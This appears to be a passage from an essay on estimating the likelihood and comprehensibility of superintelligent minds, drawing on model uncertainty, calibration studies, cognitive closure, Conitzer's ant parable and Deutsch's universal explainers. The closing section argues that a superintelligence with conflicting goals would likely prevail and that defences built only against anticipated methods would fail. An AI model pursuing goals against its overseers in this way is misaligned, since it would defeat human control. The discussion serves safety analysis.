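A flaw rate of 1 percent is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Good theories can also lack something essential. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than 1 percent of its actual age, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Extremely small probabilities are therefore suspect in themselves. *Judicial Review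 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk on the safety of particle colliders. The bell curve gives a similar figure for an IQ of 300, and in both cases the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly greater than the calculated probability.

The two doubtful numbers determine the result:

| Chance that the curve doesn't apply | Chance of such a mind if it doesn't | Total probability |
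|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 10% | About 1 in 10 |

The bottom row is the most realistic for a machine, because nobody will produce one by picking a person at random. The bell curve then has almost no effect on the answer, which is close to the 10 percent we assumed. Model uncertainty is a good reason not to dismiss minds far above ours, but it doesn't justify the 10 percent figure. Ord and colleagues have the same difficulty with colliders, where they think we have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety arguments failed.

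"Probing the Improbable" considers an objection that applies here too, that extra uncertainty might just as well make an event less likely. The paper grants that it might in general, but when a model gives an event almost zero probability, practically any alternative gives it more. The effect is reversed for events that a model makes almost certain. Suppose an argument makes superintelligence 99.99 percent likely, but there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the probability would be only 50 percent. The overall probability falls to about 97.5 percent. Humility about models therefore counts against near certainty, including near certainty that superintelligence will come.

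Another objection is that the method would make us afraid of everything, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as dangerous. The same test applies to claims about minds. Copying, greater speed and larger memory are plausible mechanisms by which a machine could surpass every human. No comparable mechanism would let it predict fair lottery draws a year ahead, so doubt about our models should raise the probability we give to machines surpassing us much more than the probability we give to them predicting the lottery.

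Their own argument might also be wrong. If there is a 90 percent chance that the report's figure of one in a billion can be taken at face value, and a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right, they calculate that the average is still about one in ten million.

### How widely to spread belief

People who try to express their uncertainty usually express too little. Kahneman and Tversky describe studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. People did worse on quantities they knew less about. Their ranges for the distance from London to Tel Aviv missed the true value in 15 percent of cases. For New Delhi to Peking, which is about as far but was less familiar to them, they gave wider ranges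 but still missed in 28 percent of cases.

Weather forecasters did much better when predicting the next day's temperature, and Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to constant practice with quick feedback. Nobody gets such feedback about superintelligent minds, so we should expect most people's estimated ranges to be far too narrow.

Wider ranges make extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose two forecasters both think it equally likely that the best machine of some future year will be more or less than twice as productive as the best scientist. One gives a 90 percent range of 1 to 4 times, and the other a range of 0.2 to 20 times. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve for each of them, they will disagree about almost everything else:

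| | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine is less productive than the best scientist | 5% | 31% |
| Chance that it is more than 10 times as productive | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Average forecast | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |

The second forecaster is more humble, and considers both a disappointing machine and an overwhelming one far more likely than the first does. The less we know, the more probability we should give to the extremes, even though we may know too little to expect any particular one. It is therefore a mistake to argue that we know too little to expect anything extreme.

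The second policy still leaves much to decide. Both forecasters spread their belief over ratios, and spreading it over differences would give less weight to very large values. According to Kahneman and Tversky, telling people to widen their ranges does little good because it gives them no idea how far to go. Forecasters have to base the width on evidence, such as how far machines have surpassed the best humans in other tasks and how much a task's result depends on luck.

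### Thoughts that may be closed to us

The third policy has support from philosophy. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. A monkey will never grasp what an electron is, and McGinn saw no reason to think human minds are free of such gaps. He thought they are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. The property would be natural, and a differently built mind might understand it easily.

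David Wolpert, a physicist who studies the limits of computation, raises a similar worry in his 2022 essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can neither ask nor answer the questions of human science, and Wolpert wonders which questions we are unable to ask. All our mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, and he suggests that this may reflect a limit of our minds rather than a feature of the world.

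Nobody can give an example to support such claims. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gets around this by making humans the more intelligent party. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, as people hope to make AI serve us, and he writes short memoirs by the humans. In the first, they build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, as the ants would want. When a disease strikes the colonies, the humans have no idea what to do, because the ants had no concept of science and never wanted them to learn any.

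Each later memoir removes one problem and introduces another. Humans who enjoy killing anteaters set up farms to breed them. Humans who are only allowed to share information can tell ants where a predator is but can't explain an infection. Humans who are only allowed to act in ways ants would recognise can lead sick ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal treatment. In one memoir, an official council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, but its members can't agree.

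Conitzer concludes that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that our concepts describe as poorly as an ant's concepts describe anteater farms. The parable makes this easy to imagine, but it assumes that the gap between machine and human is as large as the gap between human and ant, so it can't be evidence for a gap of that size. Conitzer himself suspects that many people who work on controlling advanced AI have a smaller gap in mind.

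### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch would reject the comparison with ants. He holds that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any mind can understand. Part of his case comes from computing. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run every program that any other computer can run. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program step by step. If minds are programs, no mind can perform an operation that is in principle beyond us. Other minds could then differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with machines. Deutsch also thinks that if other minds could understand a part of reality that ours could not, that part would be little different from the supernatural.

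Being able to carry out any set of instructions is not the same as being able to learn anything. An ant's brain with enough external memory might also count as a universal computer, but no ant will learn calculus. Similarly, the person in Searle's Chinese Room can follow the rules without understanding Chinese. Deutsch's argument also needs the claim that people have a universal way of creating explanations, which the theory of computation doesn't establish.

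In an online discussion of this idea, one participant asked whether universality in humans begins at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If universality is all or nothing, there must be a threshold below which people could never understand some subjects and above which a higher IQ would only help them learn faster. If it comes in degrees, another mind could have more of it than we do.

Deutsch's defenders can answer that nearly everyone is above the line, and that people who never learn quantum physics lack time, interest or good teaching. A sharp line isn't absurd, because adding a single instruction can turn a limited computer into a universal one. But their answer is hard to test, since nobody has centuries to spend on a subject. The same discussion included a thought experiment about someone with eternal youth and all human knowledge who must find a way out of a simulated universe. One person suggested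 having children and building a society that might find the way out. If that is the best strategy, universality may be a property of civilisations more than of individuals.

Our failure to notice any closed subjects is also weak evidence that there are none. A notation that can express every whole number seems complete to people who have never thought of fractions. If some ideas were beyond every human, we would probably notice only a few stubborn puzzles, as McGinn believes we do, or nothing unusual at all.

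Even if Deutsch is right, limits of time and memory can make his principle irrelevant in practice. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second. A person could do the same work by hand, but at one position a minute for eight hours a day, one second of the program's work would take about 57 years. The person could in principle play exactly as well as the program, but would run out of time on the first move of an actual game.

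The idea that humans are universal explainers matters more for understanding a superintelligence's discoveries than for making them ourselves. Finding an idea can be much harder than following it, as with a proof that takes years to discover and an afternoon to read. If the idea is right, a superintelligence could in principle teach us anything it knew, although some lessons might take longer than a lifetime. No amount of teaching would help if some subjects are closed to us. But a mind can baffle us even when we are capable of understanding everything it knows. A medieval lord who saw gunpowder for the first time had no idea what was happening, although he had the same kind of brain as the person who made it.

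### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has long argued that we can predict some things about a mind without understanding its thoughts. If he is right, we can still say something about superintelligent minds despite cognitive closure. His usual example is chess. Anyone who could predict every move Kasparov would make could play as well as he does by making those moves, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But the weaker player can still confidently predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner.

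We can be sure how a process will end while being unsure of nearly every step. In chess, a strong player keeps correcting the course of the game, so many different sequences of moves lead to the same result. We can use ratings to calculate how badly Carlsen would do against Stockfish 15 without knowing a single move. Nothing corrects the course of the weather in this way, so small uncertainties grow until a forecast for next month is almost useless.

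The prediction depends on what we know about chess. The rules fix what both players want, and thousands of games have shown how strong each of them is. Skill can also decide the result, which it can't in a lottery or in tic-tac-toe between competent players. Finally, both sides start with equal forces, which matters because a program with only its king can't checkmate anyone, however well it plays.

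We rarely know all of this outside games, and the goal is especially hard to know. In Conitzer's second memoir, an ant might have correctly predicted that the humans would become very good at what they were trying to do, but been badly wrong about what that was. Predicting that a powerful mind will succeed is little comfort to someone who doesn't know its goal.

We can still make several claims about superintelligence. A machine with a long record of beating the best people at some kind of task will probably beat them at the next task of that kind, if skill can affect the outcome. Proven limits on what programs can do, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, also apply to programs we don't understand. If a superintelligence's goals conflicted with ours and it had comparable resources, we should expect it to get its way more often than we did. We should also expect some of its methods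 to surprise us, so a defence that works only against the methods we have thought of would probably fail. Claims about which inventions it would make, or what it would want, need evidence about the particular system and how its makers trained it.
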